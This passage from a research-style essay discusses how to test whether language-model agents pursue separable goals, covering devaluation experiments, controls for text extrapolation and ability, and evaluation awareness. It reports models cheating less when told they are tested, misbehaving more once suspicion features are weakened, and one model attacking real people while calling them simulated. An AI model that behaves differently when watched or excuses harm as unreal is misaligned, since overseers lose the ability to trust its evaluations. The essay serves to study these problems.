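| Fetches the umbrella after the edit | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 112 to 1 |

If the edit fails, the researchers instead multiply the odds of 11.2 by 0.50 / 0.95, which lowers them to about 5.9. The drop is small because researchers can easily miss a goal state that exists.

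Locked doors are the easiest test to repeat. If every door doubled the odds, 20 doors would multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million. But the trials are not independent. The figure of 0.45 assumes a 50% chance that training gave the agent a general habit of going round locked doors. With the habit, it gets round 90% of them, the same as an agent that plans, and without the habit it never does. The ratio for 20 successes in a row is therefore

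0.9²⁰ / (0.5 × 0.9²⁰) = 2

which is the same as for one success. More doors would give a better estimate of how often the agent succeeds, but they can't show whether it succeeds by habit or by planning. Only a different kind of test can do that. Even then, multiplying the ratios assumes that no single habit would produce several of the results at once.

The same four results might give no evidence about whether the system has a separable goal or is continuing a story. A language model can easily continue a story in which a robot uses a lift or leaves worthless goods behind, so each result may be equally likely under either explanation.

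### Schulz and Scheuber's devaluation design

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a devaluation experiment for language-model agents with controls for this problem. Their example is compulsivity, which is repeating an action despite its unwanted consequences. In an earlier experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely than healthy people to keep responding for outcomes they had been told were now worthless. One explanation is that their goal-directed control is weak, and another is that their habits are too strong.

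The machine version has four stages:

1. Training: two identical copies of an agent learn to respond to cues for rewards. One trains briefly and the other at length.
2. Devaluation: the experimenters make an outcome worthless. They either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent that it is now worthless.
3. Test: the agent responds to the cues without feedback.
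4. Silencing: the experimenters switch off the pathway in the network that links cues directly to responses, and see whether the agent stops responding for the worthless outcome.

They also test whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. The two accounts make these predictions for an agent that keeps responding for worthless outcomes:

| | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
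|---|---|---|
| When it happens | After brief and long training alike | Only after long training |
| Knowledge of what each response earns | Impaired | Intact |
| After silencing the pathway | Keeps responding | Stops responding |

The same comparisons would help researchers interpret a failed devaluation test on the fetching robot. Suppose a copy with 200 practice trips skips worthless kits, while a copy with 20,000 keeps fetching them. If the second copy has learned what each object earns, and silencing the pathway makes it skip the kits, then a habit was overriding its ability to act on their current worth.

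Each way of devaluing the kits has a drawback. If the researchers announce the change, the agent certainly receives the information, but a language model can respond just by continuing the text in an obvious way. If they make the change silently, the agent may not notice it.

Schulz and Scheuber write that nobody has run this design, and no published run seems to have followed. The silencing stage may be the hardest to carry out, because it requires a network whose goal-directed and habitual parts researchers can tell apart. Schulz and Scheuber say that current networks rarely allow this. They still consider the silencing stage the most informative, because the agent's input stays the same, so a change in its behaviour can't be due to the input.

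### Controls for extrapolation from text

A language model's training text includes a great deal about habits and probably about devaluation experiments too. The model may produce the textbook result because that text makes it likely. Schulz and Scheuber call this extrapolation from text and propose two controls for it.

When training has changed a model's weights, researchers can test for extrapolation with a *told copy*, which is a copy of the model from before that training. The copy reads a description of the training history and then takes the same test as the trained model. In the robot example, the copy would read that it had fetched 20,000 kits for a point each and that kits now earned nothing. If it acted like the trained agent, the researchers couldn't tell the effect of training from the effect of reading a description. If it acted differently, training must have produced something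 that the description did not. The researchers would first have to check, on another task, that the copy can use such a description. Even then, reading about a history may not have the same effect as going through it.

A *forecast* is suitable when the change comes from text in the model's input, such as the record of the worthless kits. At least two language models that take no part in the experiment should read the same input, and each should predict what a person would do and what a model would do. These models should come from developers other than the tested model's. The researchers repeat the question in several wordings and decide in advance how close a prediction has to be to count as a match.

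If the forecasts get the direction and approximate size of the effect right, the experiment can't show whether the effect comes from a state of the model or from the model continuing the text. The state could still be present, since a model that had it would give the same answers. If the forecasts are wrong and the effect persists in repeated runs, researchers have a reason to look inside the model. Forecasts can also be wrong for reasons other than the model having a goal, so a wrong forecast is not itself evidence of one.

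Schulz and Scheuber applied the forecast to a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 answered an anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted how a person's score would change after reading the same texts, and their predictions matched the direction and size of both changes. One would therefore expect these scores from a continuation of the text, whether or not GPT-4 had anything like anxiety.

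Few studies use these controls. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, most of which applied psychiatric terms to machines, and found that no study of a text-trained model had used either control. Two language models classified the studies, and no human coder has checked the classifications.

Researchers need to test separately whether a character explains the agent's behaviour, because rewards can strengthen a character that the model already learned from text. They could tell a copy of the model without the reward training to play a helpful robot, or they could remove an internal feature linked to that character from the trained agent. The character is a poor explanation if the copy doesn't behave like the trained agent, or if the trained agent behaves the same without the feature. Researchers could also rewrite the task as a plain log in which the kit is "object 14". An agent that is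 pursuing the kit should behave as before, while a change in behaviour would suggest that the wording mattered.

### Controls for ability

A robot that leaves the kit upstairs may be unable to work the lift. Researchers can check for this by testing each skill separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with block stacking. Suppose the robot reads the list of locations correctly 95% of the time, works the lift 90% of the time and carries a kit without dropping it 80% of the time. If these are independent, its best possible success rate in the lift test is

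0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684

A robot that succeeds in 65% of trials is then doing nearly as well as it can. If it succeeds in only 20%, poor skills can't fully explain its failures.

The method depends on short tasks requiring less goal-directedness than long ones. If the robot makes little effort even when its only task is to work the lift, the researchers will underestimate its ability and wrongly conclude that it did its best.

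False beliefs can cause failures too. Arghal and colleagues let their agent see the whole grid, partly because even leading models did badly when they could see only part of it, often revisiting places they had already been. The fetching robot should have a full map, unless the researchers want to test how it searches. Before each trip, they could also ask the robot where it thinks the kit is.

The task's difficulty needs to stay the same. Arghal and colleagues compared each grid with versions that had equally long routes, including one that swapped the start and the goal. For the locked-door test, a fair comparison would be an open route as long as the detour. Otherwise, a robot that often gets lost on long trips might seem to have given up on the kit.

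### When the system recognises the test

Locked doors and crates of worthless kits look like parts of an experiment. Participants in psychology studies who guess what the experimenter expects may act accordingly. Similarly, a language model trained on text about devaluation experiments could skip the kits because that is the expected result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Researchers should therefore expect a capable agent to suspect that it is being tested.

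A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A model with both could recognise every test of the fetching robot without that recognition affecting the results.

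The evidence on invariance is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

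In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence told it that its environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They suggest that researchers can't assume a new model will behave the same whether or not it is told it is being tested just because an older one did.

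The researchers could run each intervention on the fetching robot in four versions: one that doesn't mention a test, one that says this is a test, one that gives the test's real purpose, and one that gives a false purpose, such as measuring battery use. If the robot skips worthless kits only when told the real purpose, it is probably responding to what it thinks the researchers want. If it skips them in all four versions, that explanation is much weaker, although the robot might disbelieve the false purpose.

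More realistic tests would also help. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method that starts from real user conversations with identifying details removed. If the robot worked in a real building, researchers could start from records of ordinary deliveries and change only one thing, such as whether a door is open.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes weakening features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more, so its good behaviour had apparently depended partly on suspicion. If the robot's results stayed the same after a similar edit, suspicion would be a poor explanation for them, though researchers would need to check that the edit had not damaged the robot's other abilities.

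### What a pass and a failure would show

If the robot passes all six tests and the controls make the other explanations unlikely, the researchers could say that, in simulated buildings like this one, its behaviour depends on which object it is pursuing and that object's current value. They could also say that changing one internal state makes it pursue a different object without changing its knowledge or skills.

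They could not say that the robot has no other goals, or that it would behave the same way in a very different place. They also wouldn't know exactly what its goal is, as Rajcic and Søgaard warn. For example, the robot might want any white box with a red cross on it. Putting a similar but useless box on the way to the kit would test that possibility, but others would remain.

How to interpret a failure depends on the test and the controls. If the robot can't work the lift even when that is its only task, failing the lift test is not evidence about its goal. If it can read the list of locations and still goes to room 3, the researchers can say that it follows the sign, and that its earlier success was only goal-like behaviour towards the kit.

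A robot that keeps fetching worthless kits is harder to interpret. It may be acting out of habit, since its fetching does not depend on what the kits earn. But it may also treat bringing the kit as an end in itself, or treat every request as an order even though it is allowed to skip requests. The researchers could test for obedience by having the screen list what is in stock without requesting anything.

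A failure also still counts when the model believes the situation is unreal. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, if the robot broke into a private office to get the kit and wrote that the building was not real, its testers should still count the break-in as a failure.

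The robot might also pass all the behavioural tests even though changing its internal states never redirects it. The researchers could then say that it pursues the kit flexibly and that they have found no separable goal. To say that it probably has none, they would need to show that their methods can find one when it exists. They could train a similar agent with a built-in goal state and see whether colleagues who don't know where that state is can locate it with the same methods.
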